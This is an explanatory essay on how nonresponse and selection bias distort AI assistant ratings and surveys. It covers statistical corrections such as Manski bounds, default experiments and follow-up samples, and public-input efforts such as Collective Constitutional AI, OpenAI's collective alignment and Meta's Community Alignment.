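For each topic, a company observes only the shares of answers that get a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, but there are three unknowns: the share of answers that satisfy people and the two response rates. The ratings example therefore had more than one solution. Each row of this table fits the example's 0.72% thumbs-up and 0.28% thumbs-down exactly.

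| Answers that satisfy | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 72% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 0.8% | 2.8% |

More ratings would make the 0.72% and the 0.28% more precise, but every row would still fit. A company also can't choose between corrections by checking which one fits the feedback best. In Morandi and Viswanathan's test, the basic model fitted almost as well as the informed one but was 26 points off the true value.

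We could correct the sample if we also knew how many times more likely dissatisfied users are to rate than satisfied users. Multiplying the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down by that number gives the true ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users. Morandi and Viswanathan write that industry surveys put the number between 1.5 and 6. In the ratings example, that range means 79% to 94% of answers could be satisfactory. Their default of 2.5 gives 87%, which is almost as far above the true 80% as the raw 72% is below it.

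#### Where does the prior knowledge come from?

The model's starting assumptions suited the simulation well. The model assumed that satisfied users respond 7% of the time, which was exactly their average in the simulation, where rates ranged from 2% to 12% depending on the topic. Real rates can be far lower. The programmers at Google rated only 0.6% of their exchanges, so a company with a rate that low would have to replace the 7% with its own figure.

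Morandi and Viswanathan suggest taking that figure from a feedback dashboard. But a dashboard shows thumbs-up as a share of all answers, which depends on both how many users are satisfied and how often satisfied users rate. To separate the two, they assume that about half of all answers are satisfactory, and then set the figure equal to the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up.

This shortcut reproduces the assumption, because multiplying the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down by its own inverse always gives 1, meaning that 50% of users are satisfied. In the ratings example, the method's estimate would centre near 50%, although the true figure is 80%.

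The researchers deny that this is circular. They say the model treats these figures loosely and the shortcut does little harm when between 30% and 70% of answers are satisfactory, a range they consider wider than is reasonable for any commercial product. But in the deployment they cite as their motivation, the corrected figure was 83%, which is outside that range.

Treating the figures as approximate does help the method reflect its uncertainty. In 50 simulated runs, its 95% interval always included the true value. But the intervals were typically about 40 percentage points wide. In the main test, the interval ran from 38% to 72%, so a company with that result wouldn't know whether most of its answers satisfied people.

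#### No real users yet

This test used GPT-4's scores as the truth and hid most of them by simulation, so it shows how well the method recovers a model's opinion of the answers. Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge this and leave a test on a real deployment for later.

The figures of 34% and 83% don't fill that gap. They come from Gupta and Morandi's earlier filing, *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (2025). The later paper identifies the core of that filing as the basic two-stage model, which missed by 26 points.

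Morandi and Viswanathan also recommend checking the method against a small set of conversations whose quality people have judged. This is better advice than the dashboard shortcut. If 1,000 randomly chosen users all said whether an answer had satisfied them, the company would know the overall satisfaction rate to within about 2.5 percentage points and would hardly need the correction to estimate it. It could still use the sample to estimate how much more likely dissatisfied users are to leave a rating, then use that estimate to correct the much larger set of ratings and get results for each topic.

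### What would a company need to know about non-users?

To reweight its data, a company needs each respondent's traits but only totals for everyone else, as Andridge explains for the vaccine surveys. It therefore doesn't have to identify individual non-users. The company can get many of these facts.

| Fact | Where a company could get it |
|---|---|
| How many people switched the assistant off or never used it | Its own records |
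| The population's age, sex, education and income | Census figures |
| The same traits for people who rate | Asking them, or account details where it has them |
| How many people distrust AI or worry about privacy | Surveys of the general public |
| The same attitudes among people who rate | Asking them the same questions |
| How many users are willing and how many are passive | An experiment that varies the default |
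| What refusers and other non-users want | Asking them |

Weighting by attitudes to AI would probably help more than weighting by another demographic trait, but it is harder to do. There is no official count of people who distrust AI. Bradley and colleagues note a similar problem with political party, since there is no definitive count of party supporters among American adults. Ipsos took its party figures from telephone polls for some of its waves, and an AI company could use survey results in the same way, accepting their margin of error. Like the Xbox researchers, it should also ask people about their attitudes when they first get the assistant, because using it may change those attitudes.

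An experiment with the default would show how many users would turn the assistant on themselves, but it wouldn't identify which raters are among them. To find out, the company would have to ask raters whether they would have turned it on. Some passive users who have come to like the assistant will say yes, so the answers will probably overstate how many raters were willing from the start.

Even with all this, the company has to assume that people who distrust AI but use the assistant want the same things as people who distrust it and stay away. The vaccine surveys made the same kind of assumption about people of the same age, sex and state, and it appears to have failed. The company can test its assumption only by getting answers from some of the people who stayed away.

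## What can be done about people who leave no data?

Reweighting can't correct for refusers or for people who stay silent because of their opinion. A company can instead work out how much these missing people could change its result, or collect new evidence about them.

### A range instead of a number

When some people don't answer, a single estimate usually rests on assumptions that nobody can test, but the answers still limit what the true figure can be, as Horowitz and Manski (1995) showed. For a yes-or-no question, the limits follow from simple arithmetic:

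share who would say yes = (share who answered × yes among them) + (share missing × yes among the missing)

The only unknown is how many of the missing people would say yes. The result is lowest if none of them would and highest if all of them would.

In the earlier example, 530 of 1,000 people wanted an assistant to volunteer suggestions. Suppose the company knows that exactly 510 of the 900 willing and passive users want this, but knows nothing about the 100 refusers. The true share must then be between 51% and 61%. These limits, called Manski bounds, always differ by the share of people who are missing, so more data from the same 900 people can't narrow the gap.

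A ten-point range can be narrow enough to be useful. Here the company can say that most people want suggestions, whatever the refusers think. But if users rate only 1% of answers, and 72% of those ratings are thumbs-up, the share of all answers that satisfied people could be anywhere from 0.7% to 99.7%.

To get a narrower range, the company has to assume something about the people who didn't respond. Dominitz and Manski (2024) show how different assumptions change an election poll's margin of error in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*. In summer 2024, pollsters for The New York Times and Siena College called more than 113,000 US voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of 1.4%. Of those who chose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, 54.4% preferred Trump. Each margin in the table is the largest typical error that the assumption allows, including error from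 people who didn't answer.

| Assumption about people who didn't answer | Estimate for Trump | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| They are like those who did | 54.4% | 1.3 points |
| None | 50.1% | 49.3 points |
| Between 30% and 70% of them prefer Trump | 50.1% | 19.7 points |
| Their support for Trump is 0 to 10 points lower | 49.5% | 5.1 points |

Under the last assumption Trump is slightly behind, although the respondents' answers are the same. Interviewing a million people at the same response rate would hardly reduce the three larger margins. Weighting by age or education wouldn't help in the second row either, because a pollster who knows nothing about the people who didn't answer also knows nothing about the ones in any particular age or education group.

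The same approach works for ratings. If the company assumes that between 50% and 90% of unrated answers satisfied people, the overall figure is also between about 50% and 90%. If it assumes that satisfaction with unrated answers is within ten percentage points of the 72% for rated ones, the range is about 62% to 82%. Because 99% of answers are unrated, the result depends almost entirely on the assumption, but other people can at least dispute it if the company publishes it.

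### When choices follow the default

A company can face the same problem even with complete records of everyone's settings. Suppose it randomly gives half its users an assistant that is off by default and the other half one that is on by default. In the first group, 20% switch it on. In the second, 90% keep it on and 10% switch it off.

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, use the people who go against the default to estimate what others want. In this example, the willing users (20%) and the refusers (10%) make up the 30% who choose consistently, and two-thirds of these want the assistant:

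share of consistent choosers who want it = 20% / (20% + 10%) = 67%

The other 70% are passive users, and their settings are no evidence of what they want. The share of the population that wants the assistant could be anywhere from 20%, if no passive users want it, to 90%, if all of them do. These are Manski bounds again, with the passive users' preferences as the missing data.

The method depends on four assumptions:

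1. The default doesn't change what people want. This fails if people come to like an assistant by using it, as some households seem to have done with their electricity plan.
2. The two groups are alike, which random assignment takes care of.
3. People who would make the same choice under both defaults want what they choose. This fails if, for example, they misunderstand what the assistant does with their data.
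4. Nobody does the opposite of the default. Without this assumption, the range in the example widens to between 10% and 100%.

Goldin and Reck applied the method to the company that Madrian and Shea had studied. In their data, 49% of employees were in the pension plan when it was opt-in and 86% when it was opt-out. About 63% therefore chose the same option under either default, and 78% of these wanted to be in the plan. Among all employees, the share who wanted to be in the plan was between 49% and 86%.

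Goldin and Reck narrowed the range with further assumptions. Groups of employees who were more consistent also tended to want the pension more. If that holds for individuals too, at most 78% of all employees wanted it. If employees of the same age, sex, race and pay wanted the same thing whether or not they followed the default, the figure is 75%. A model in which people follow the default when little is at stake for them gives 69%. Under all of these assumptions, about half or more of the employees wanted the pension.

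#### Making the choice easier

A company can learn about some passive users by making the setting easier to understand or change. In an invented example from Goldin and Reck, a company wants to use its customers' data for advertising. When the setting is off by default, 40% of customers allow this, and when it is on by default, 65% do. So 75% make the same choice under either default, and 53% of those customers agree to share their data.

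Suppose the company then tests a simpler control, and the figures become 45% and 50%, so 95% of customers now choose consistently. Of the extra 20%, 5 points are customers who want to share their data and 15 are customers who don't. Therefore, among the people who had followed the default because the original control was too hard to use, three-quarters prefer privacy. The company would have missed this if it had assumed that passive customers want the same as everyone else.

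#### What Firefox's figures leave out

Mozilla can't use this method on its published figures because they cover only one default. About 1% of users blocked all of Firefox's AI features when they were on by default, but nobody knows how many would have turned them on if they had been off by default. If 1% would have, half of the consistent choosers want the features. If 20% would have, 95% of them do. Both possibilities fit Mozilla's figures equally well, so the share of all users who want the features could be anything from zero to 99%.

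### Experiments on the assistant itself

To narrow these ranges without relying on assumptions alone, a company has to run an experiment or ask people. The table compares five ways to do it.

| Design | What it identifies | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the default | How many users are willing, passive or refusing | Some get an assistant they don't want, and others have to find the switch |
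| Require a choice | What people pick when they can't ignore the question | It interrupts everyone, including people with no opinion |
| Hide the feature at random | How the feature changes behaviour and satisfaction | Some people lose a feature they rely on |
| Follow up a random sample of silent users | What most silent users think | A few people get messages they may not want |
| Randomise how prominently the company asks for ratings | Whether the usual raters differ from people who need more prompting | Some people see more requests |

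It would be especially useful to combine the first two designs by adding a third random group that has to choose. Suppose 60% of that group choose the assistant. Willing users account for 20 percentage points of this, so the other 40 must come from passive users. Passive users are 70% of the population, so about 57% of them want the assistant. This assumes that people who have to choose pick what they prefer, though some may click whatever closes the window fastest.

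Randomising whether the assistant starts on does little harm because people can change the setting. Randomising the default for training on people's chats is more serious, because some people whose setting starts on would have refused if asked, and a company can't easily remove their chats from a trained model. The company could avoid this by recording which setting people keep but not training on anyone's chats until it has asked them directly.

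No AI company appears to have published an experiment with either default. In 2025, Anthropic came close to requiring existing users to choose whether to allow training on their data, but the switch was already on.

Hiding the feature from some users is the easiest test to run, and it covers people who never give feedback because the company can compare the behaviour of everyone in both groups. The Washington Post published such a test of its AI answers, but outside researchers had to use a browser extension to run one on Google's AI Overviews. The test can't show what people want if they have already removed the feature.

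### Following up a sample of silent users

The most direct way to find out what silent users think is to choose some of them at random and try hard to get an answer from each. Statisticians have known this method since 1946, when Hansen and Hurwitz proposed it for postal surveys. It combines the two sets of answers in proportion to the groups they represent:

overall result = (share who answered at first × their result) + (share who didn't × result from the follow-up)

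*Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Smith, 2009) describes a survey sent to about 100,000 nurses in California and 65,000 in Pennsylvania. In California 27% replied, and in Pennsylvania 39% did. Researchers then randomly picked 1,300 of the nurses who had not replied, offered them money and gave them a shorter questionnaire. Of this group, 91% replied.

In California, 10.6% of the nurses in the follow-up were men, compared with 6.0% of those who had replied at first, and 15.8% were Filipino, compared with 10.0%. But in each state, the two groups gave their hospitals the same average rating. Nurses in the follow-up scored slightly higher on burnout than the first group in Pennsylvania, and the same in California. The demographic differences between the groups were therefore a poor guide to which opinions would differ.

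Smith points out that where the first survey turned out to be unbiased, as with the hospital ratings, combining it with the small follow-up made the estimate more than four times less precise. But the researchers could only learn that the first survey was unbiased by doing the follow-up.

An AI company could ask 1,000 randomly chosen users about an answer they hadn't rated. If 900 reply and 80% of them were satisfied, then between 72% and 82% of the whole sample was satisfied, even if the company assumes nothing about the other 100. Sampling error widens that range by about three points at each end. Such a survey is far more informative than a million volunteered ratings, but the company has to keep following up with people who haven't replied. If only 500 reply and 80% of them were satisfied, the range is 40% to 90%.

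Following up a small sample also keeps the cost down. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) reports that the Canadian Social Survey has twice limited its expensive telephone follow-up to a random part of its sample. No AI company appears to have published anything similar. Anthropic's interviews with Claude users reached only volunteers.

### Varying the request for a rating

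A company can also learn about silent users by changing how it asks for ratings. Suppose a random half of users see only the usual thumbs buttons. They rate 1% of answers, and 72% of their ratings are positive. The other half also see a question below each answer. They rate 4% of answers, and 76% of their ratings are positive.

Both halves get equally good answers, so the gap shows that at least one set of ratings is unrepresentative. If everyone who would use the buttons would also answer the question, the company can calculate what the extra raters think:

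(4% × 76% − 1% × 72%) / 3% = 77%

Even with the question, 96% of answers get no rating. The economist James Heckman developed a selection model for problems like this. It assumes that people's opinions and their hidden willingness to respond follow a joint bell curve. The experiment shows how opinion changes as people become less willing to rate, and the model extends this trend to those who never do.

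In the example, assuming a bell curve gives an overall satisfaction rate of about 88%. Assuming a straight-line trend through the same numbers gives more than 200%, which is impossible. With no assumed trend, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 99%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that raters are unusual, but the 88% comes mostly from assuming a bell curve.

#### What makes a good request

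The request must change how many people respond without appealing more to one side, according to Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*. If the company asked "Are you enjoying the assistant?", happy users might be especially likely to respond, and the model would overestimate how happy silent users are. When Bailey applied a related method to a 2019 survey, the estimate of support for Trump in the Midwest was 10 points higher than with ordinary weighting. There is no official count to check that estimate against, so the result shows that such a correction can be large but not that it is right.

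The request must also noticeably change the response rate. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) examined a survey that had randomly varied its title, questionnaire, an advance postcard and whether a payment was visible. Together these had no detectable effect on who responded, so they couldn't help correct the results. By contrast, in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), the completion rate for a survey of professors was about 1.9% with no incentive or reminder and 4.5% with two of each. The reminders had much more effect than the incentives.

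#### When the correction made things worse

A survey in Norway let researchers check these methods against the truth. In April 2020, Statistics Norway invited a random sample of adults to answer questions about their work during the COVID-19 lockdown, and randomly varied their chances of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) compared the results with official records, which also covered people who didn't take part.

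| Method | Share employed before the lockdown |
|---|---|
| Official records | 57% |
| People who took part, uncorrected | 65% |
| Manski bounds | 30% to 83% |
| Heckman's model | 83% |

Heckman's model was much further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. Dutz and colleagues think this is because some of the people who didn't take part had seen the invitation and declined, while others never saw it. Of the people who responded early without needing an incentive, 65% had been employed, compared with about 92% of those who responded early only because of the incentive and 55% of those who responded only after a late reminder. The model used the incentives alone, so it wrongly treated everyone who hadn't taken part as more likely to have a job.

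The incentive results suggested that nonparticipants were at least as likely to have been employed as participants. Adding even this weaker assumption narrowed the Manski bounds so much that they no longer included the true value. Dutz and colleagues got closer with a model that used both incentives and reminders and treated the two reasons for not taking part separately.

AI assistants probably have the same two kinds of silent user. Some see a request for a rating and dismiss it, while others have stopped opening the app and never see it. Unlike Statistics Norway, a company can record whether the request appeared on the screen. It should use the experiment to draw conclusions only about people who saw the request, and follow up a sample of the others.

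Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, already has some of what this requires. It sometimes asks users how a session is going, and Anthropic records their rating from 1 to 3 or the fact that they dismissed the question. A setting controls the probability that the question appears. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the results or an experiment that varies the request.

### Does this defeat people's choice?

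Someone who turns off training and then gets an email asking why may feel that the company has ignored their answer. Learning about people who declined to be studied could defeat the purpose of letting them decline. Even if the company never contacts them, it could still estimate what they want and use that to get better at persuading them to allow training.

The objection is strong against using data that people have refused to provide, but weaker against asking them a question. A person who doesn't want a company to read their chats may be happy to say what they dislike about the assistant. But the company can't assume this, and should accept a refusal. Respecting refusals makes the follow-up less informative, because the range of possible results widens with each person the company stops contacting.

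For people who refuse to share data, some methods need only a count. Manski bounds use the number of people missing, and Goldin and Reck's method uses the number who changed each setting. Neither requires the company to read a conversation or work out what any individual wants. But the company may not be able to count people who have also turned off usage reporting.

A company can also separate ratings from training. For the Claude Code question, Anthropic stores no part of the conversation and says it can't use the responses to train its models. Users who refuse training can therefore answer without giving up their chats, which isn't true of a thumbs-down. But Anthropic doesn't show the question to people who have turned off telemetry (the automatic reporting of how they use the tool) or set the tool not to track them, which respects their choice but leaves them out of the ratings.

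A separate sample avoids much of the conflict. The company, or preferably an independent organisation, could recruit people from the general public, explain the study and pay those who agree to take part. Some participants will have switched the assistant off or refused training, and they can describe what they want without the company looking at their accounts. The independent organisation could give the company only the totals, so that the company can't link an answer to a user.

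The people who care most about privacy will probably decline this too. Suppose half of the 100 refusers in the earlier example would agree to take part, and 20% of a random sample of them want suggestions. This adds 10 people to the 510 the company already knows want suggestions, and leaves 50 unknown. The range narrows from 51–61% to 52–57%, and the company can publish it without putting more pressure on the people who said no twice.

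## Whose preferences should count, and how can non-users be asked?

Statistical methods can't determine which population's preferences should count. In the earlier example, 57% of willing and passive users wanted an assistant to volunteer suggestions, compared with 53% of the whole population. Both figures are accurate, so a company that acts on one of them is choosing whose preferences to count.

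One view is that a product should answer to its users, because they know what they need and live with the results. Letting other people's tastes override theirs would be paternalistic. Unhappy users can also leave, which gives the company a reason to listen. The threat of leaving is weaker for a default-on assistant, because someone whose employer chose it can't easily leave, and anyone who does leave stops counting as a user.

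Others would count everyone an assistant affects, much as a factory should consider the neighbours who breathe its smoke as well as its customers. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) call this group the stakeholder population and say that developers would ideally consider all its members' preferences. The group includes small children and animals, who would need someone to speak for them. It is hard to limit, because a widely used assistant affects almost everyone a little.

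A third view is that widely used systems need publicly accountable rules, because those rules work somewhat like laws. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review by a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, warns that otherwise "private defaults become global rules". *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) argues, following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, that people may also accept a rule they dislike if a fair process produced it. The main objections are that a majority can ignore minorities and that the public may want to restrict what adults do in private.

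### Three decisions

All three views imply that users should decide how long answers are, because a long answer takes more of the reader's time and hardly affects anyone else. The company still has to count users' preferences fairly, because the people who rate answers most often may want longer ones than someone who asks one question a week.

Contested political questions are harder. Suppose a user asks whether a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would help the US economy. The user may prefer an answer that agrees with them, and one such conversation does little harm. But if the assistant leans the same way in millions of conversations, it could affect an election, and everyone lives under the government that wins. The public therefore has a strong claim to decide whether assistants should take sides. That claim doesn't extend to facts, so the assistant should report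 the results of basic income trials correctly even if most people are wrong about them.

Counting only users' preferences works worst when an assistant helps one person in a way that harms another. Suppose a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The manager might give a useful answer a thumbs-up, and the women who never got an interview wouldn't know the assistant had helped. But giving everyone affected a veto would go too far, because a landlord could then block help with a tenant's justified complaint. A general rule is fairer, because people can judge it without knowing which side of a dispute they will be on. The public could set such rules, provided it hears from the people most at risk, who may be too few to win a vote.

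### The same votes, three winners

Deciding whose preferences count doesn't settle what those people want as a group. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into one decision, explains why. In this example, the votes come from Conitzer and colleagues, and the options are three ways of handling a political question.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
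|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Balance | Refusal | Opinion |
| 4 | Balance | Opinion | Refusal |
| 9 | Refusal | Opinion | Balance |
| 4 | Opinion | Balance | Refusal |
| 2 | Opinion | Refusal | Balance |

A Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Opinion wins with 25 points, against 24 for refusal and 20 for balance. Under instant-runoff voting, opinion drops out because it has the fewest first places, and balance then beats refusal 12–11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Balance beats refusal 12–11, refusal beats opinion 13–10, and opinion beats balance 15–8, so the majorities form a circle. The method ignores the narrowest result, so refusal wins.

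Standard reward-model training behaves like a Borda count under the conditions described earlier, so a company that uses it has chosen a voting rule, perhaps without realising it. Near-duplicate answers can also change the result. Suppose 52% of people prefer a balanced answer to a refusal. If the company offers everyone two almost identical balanced answers and a refusal, and counts only first choices, the 52% may split evenly, with 26% for each balanced answer, and the refusal would then win with 48%. Conitzer and colleagues point out that such duplicates are likely among a chatbot's answers, and that the Borda count handles them badly too.

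Research on these problems has grown since. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys it and describes alignment as finding fair principles for including the different values people hold. On this view, choosing a voting rule is part of deciding whose preferences count.

### Letting the public write the rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults through a survey company and matched them to the US population on age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match on race because of limits in the company's tracking tools.

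Participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, which left 275. They then took the statements with the broadest support until they had 95 ideas, the same number as in the constitution, or list of principles, that Anthropic was using to train its models.

About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on adapting to people with disabilities, and it included a request for "clear and concise answers". Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did about equally well on maths and language tests, and raters found them about equally helpful. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories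 tested. It was more likely to decline to give political opinions, but also more likely to answer questions about facts that some people dispute. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, for example, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

Anthropic added a principle from this project to Claude's constitution that encourages respect for disability rights (*Model Card Claude 3*, 2024). But it published a rewritten constitution in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*). Anthropic calls the current document, *Claude’s Constitution*, the final authority on its vision for Claude, so the 2024 addition is weak evidence of how much influence the public has now.

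#### Did the majority rule?

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the project involved a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues had tried to prevent this. Their software sorted participants by voting pattern into two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other that did, and a statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included.

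Suppose 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 79% of all participants then support it, but its score is 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.48, so it fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes. A third of the participants could therefore block a rule that most people liked.

A smaller minority could not. If 5% of participants all belonged to the larger group and opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score about 0.92. The objection therefore holds only for small minorities, such as people with a rare disability. Protecting them would require rights that no vote can remove, or a separate consultation.

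### Comparing people's choices with a company's rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started from the Model Spec, the company's existing rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US. All had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices.

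An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends on how the AI model interpreted the rules, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings. The comparison also doesn't show whether ChatGPT follows those rules in practice.

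OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, including one on writing political content for broad audiences, but declined or postponed others on tailored political content and erotica, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). The participants were less restrictive than the company on erotica, so public input doesn't always make an assistant more paternalistic.

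OpenAI had a reasonable argument for caution about political content. Participants had judged individual answers without considering how someone could use the same permission to manipulate people on a large scale. But after consulting the public, the company made the decision itself, without putting this argument to participants or checking its final proposals with them.

#### Reasons as well as rankings

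*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) reports more responses from the same participants. The basic-income and hiring questions above come from this study. For each request, participants rated criteria for what an answer should do or avoid on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own.

Participants wanted answers about basic income to include evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides, and on average they opposed a one-sided answer. When a manager asked a question that involved a stereotype and possible discrimination, they wanted the assistant to challenge the stereotype and warn the manager about the penalties for discrimination. On average, they opposed helping the manager even within the law. Managers who ask such questions would probably rate the answers differently.

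The method is less useful for deciding how long answers should be. Hitzig and colleagues note that an answer meeting every criterion in a full list could be far too long. People who rate each addition separately don't have to read all the additions together.

On average, only about 17 people reviewed each request, and when one of them added a criterion, nobody else rated it. Even if the 17 were a random sample, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points, so the findings for any one request are rough. The researchers also tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. People preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, which is better than chance but leaves a lot of disagreement. OpenAI released the criteria as research data and says they represent the participants' views,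 not its own.

### When the answer people want isn't offered

A representative sample can still give misleading results if everyone has to choose between similar answers. The Meta study *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every answer on offer is secular, the data can't show that anyone wanted a religious one.

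For one study, YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday requests, participants chose among an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model and three answers written to express different values. The usual English answers of 21 models matched only 41% of people's preferences.

That figure leaves out every case where someone chose the ordinary Llama answer, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%. The survey is good evidence that people's values vary more than the models' answers did, but it doesn't show that 59% of people disliked those models' answers. Newer models may also behave differently.

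The proposed remedy is to ask the model for answers that represent diverse values. When the researchers drew four ordinary answers from the same model, an average of only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. When they asked for four diverse answers, 60% of the sets did. They then trained models on the choices of an AI judge that always favoured traditional values. The trained models beat the originals at expressing those values in 49–62% of comparisons, depending on the method, when the judge chose among ordinary answers, and in 70–83% when it chose among diverse ones.

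Meta used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. The researchers wanted the annotators to resemble users of generative AI, so even perfect recruitment would have left non-users under-represented. Annotators over 55 often struggled with the software and needed help by video call, and 69% of the Indian annotators were men. The instructions were in English, so everyone needed to know some. Zhang and colleagues offer the data to other researchers but do not describe any resulting change to a Meta assistant.

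### Who joins a panel?

The Collective Intelligence Project asks people about AI more regularly than any of these companies. Its Global Dialogues bring together about 1,000 people from more than 70 countries every two months, according to Prolific, the company that recruits them. Kirk and colleagues also recruited their PRISM participants through Prolific. Prolific's participants sign up to answer questions online for money, so they choose to take part, as do people who rate a chatbot's answers.

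The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 67% of participants used AI for emotional support at least once a month. In Pew's survey, only 49% of American adults used chatbots for anything. The surveys cover different countries, but the gap suggests that keen AI users are over-represented in Global Dialogues. The project's reports also give different participant totals. The index reports more than 6,000 people in seven rounds, while *Democracy and AI* reports over 10,000 in six. Each round had about 1,000 people, so the lower figure is more plausible.

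The wording of the findings also needs checking. According to the index, 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. *Democracy and AI* reports that 58% agreed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local representatives. If both figures come from the same question, the index presents a view about what AI could do as a view about current chatbots.

The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, the AI company Cohere and several government bodies used its dialogues to check their assumptions and plan evaluations. It also says that tests built with its evaluation tool influenced how developers tuned models, but names no specific behaviour that a developer changed. It planned to question the same people repeatedly in 2026, which could show how their views change as they start using AI.

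Each project also left out some of the people whose views are hardest to get.

| Project | People it aimed to represent | People it missed or under-represented |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | US adults | People unfamiliar with generative AI |
| OpenAI's survey | A diverse group worldwide | People who can't read English |
| Community Alignment | Generative AI users in five countries | Older people and those without English |
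| Global Dialogues | The world's population | People outside online panels |

Huang and colleagues screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because some answers in an earlier trial had been unusable. They thought the screening would cause little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But if it removed the other 42%, and support for some rule was ten points lower among them, the survey would overstate support by about four points.

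### Opinions about something unfamiliar

Even in a better sample, people may have no settled view. Some PRISM participants gave very different scores to nearly identical exchanges, even though they had just used the models. Someone who has never used one may find it even harder to say how it should behave. It is also easier to agree that an assistant should be helpful and harmless than to decide what it should do when it can't be both, and Huang and colleagues left conflicts between principles to the model.

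Explaining the trade-offs and asking again later would help, but whoever writes the explanation can influence the result. Conitzer and colleagues raise a similar worry about correcting people's answers for inconsistency or bias. A company could use such corrections to remove feedback it finds inconvenient, so it should publish the original answers too.

People also can't always predict how they will feel about something they haven't used. Many households in the electricity experiment seem to have come to like a plan they would not have signed up for. A non-user may say they want thorough answers, then find them tiring after a week. Users may enjoy a flattering answer, then regret following its advice. Neither a survey of non-users nor a thumbs-up is enough on its own.

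Non-users can judge what an assistant does to them without having used one. A job applicant can say whether an assistant should help a manager discriminate, just as someone who doesn't drive can have an informed opinion about speed limits.

### Which evidence for which decision?

The best approach is to combine the sources and use each for the decisions it can inform.

| Decision | Main evidence | What another source adds |
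|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | Ratings and later follow-ups from a random sample of users | People who stopped using it can say whether length was a reason |
| Taking sides in politics | A random sample of the public, with results for each political group | Experts can check the facts |
| Helping one person at another's expense | The public, including people likely to be harmed | Logs can show how often such requests occur |

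For political questions, agreement between opposing groups is more useful than a simple majority. The Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives what makes an AI politically biased, and found over 70% agreement across the groups. A company could test its models against the standards these groups share, but it would still have to decide how to handle their disagreements.

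Non-users need to be asked about specific behaviour. Anthropic's Public Record reached many of them, but asked about their hopes, fears and views on regulation rather than which of two answers an assistant should give. A better study would recruit people through randomly chosen addresses, offer help to those who aren't online, and show everyone the same real answers from an assistant. Lending the assistant to a random half of the non-users, as suggested earlier for attitudes to AI, would also show whether using it changes which answers they prefer.

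A company can be more confident in a rule if users and non-users agree about it. If they disagree, averaging the two results would hide the choice of which group to follow. The company should publish both figures and explain why it followed one group, as a public body might after a consultation.

### An assistant for each person

Personalisation seems to avoid the choice of whose preferences should count, because one user could have short answers and another long ones. OpenAI writes that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone, and Conitzer and colleagues compare building several AI systems to friends splitting up to eat at different restaurants.

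Personalization works well for answer length, especially if people can ask for what they want. It works less well when the assistant has to guess, because passive users provide much less evidence about their tastes than active users do and may keep getting answers that suit someone else. Many people will also leave the settings alone, so the company still has to choose a default.

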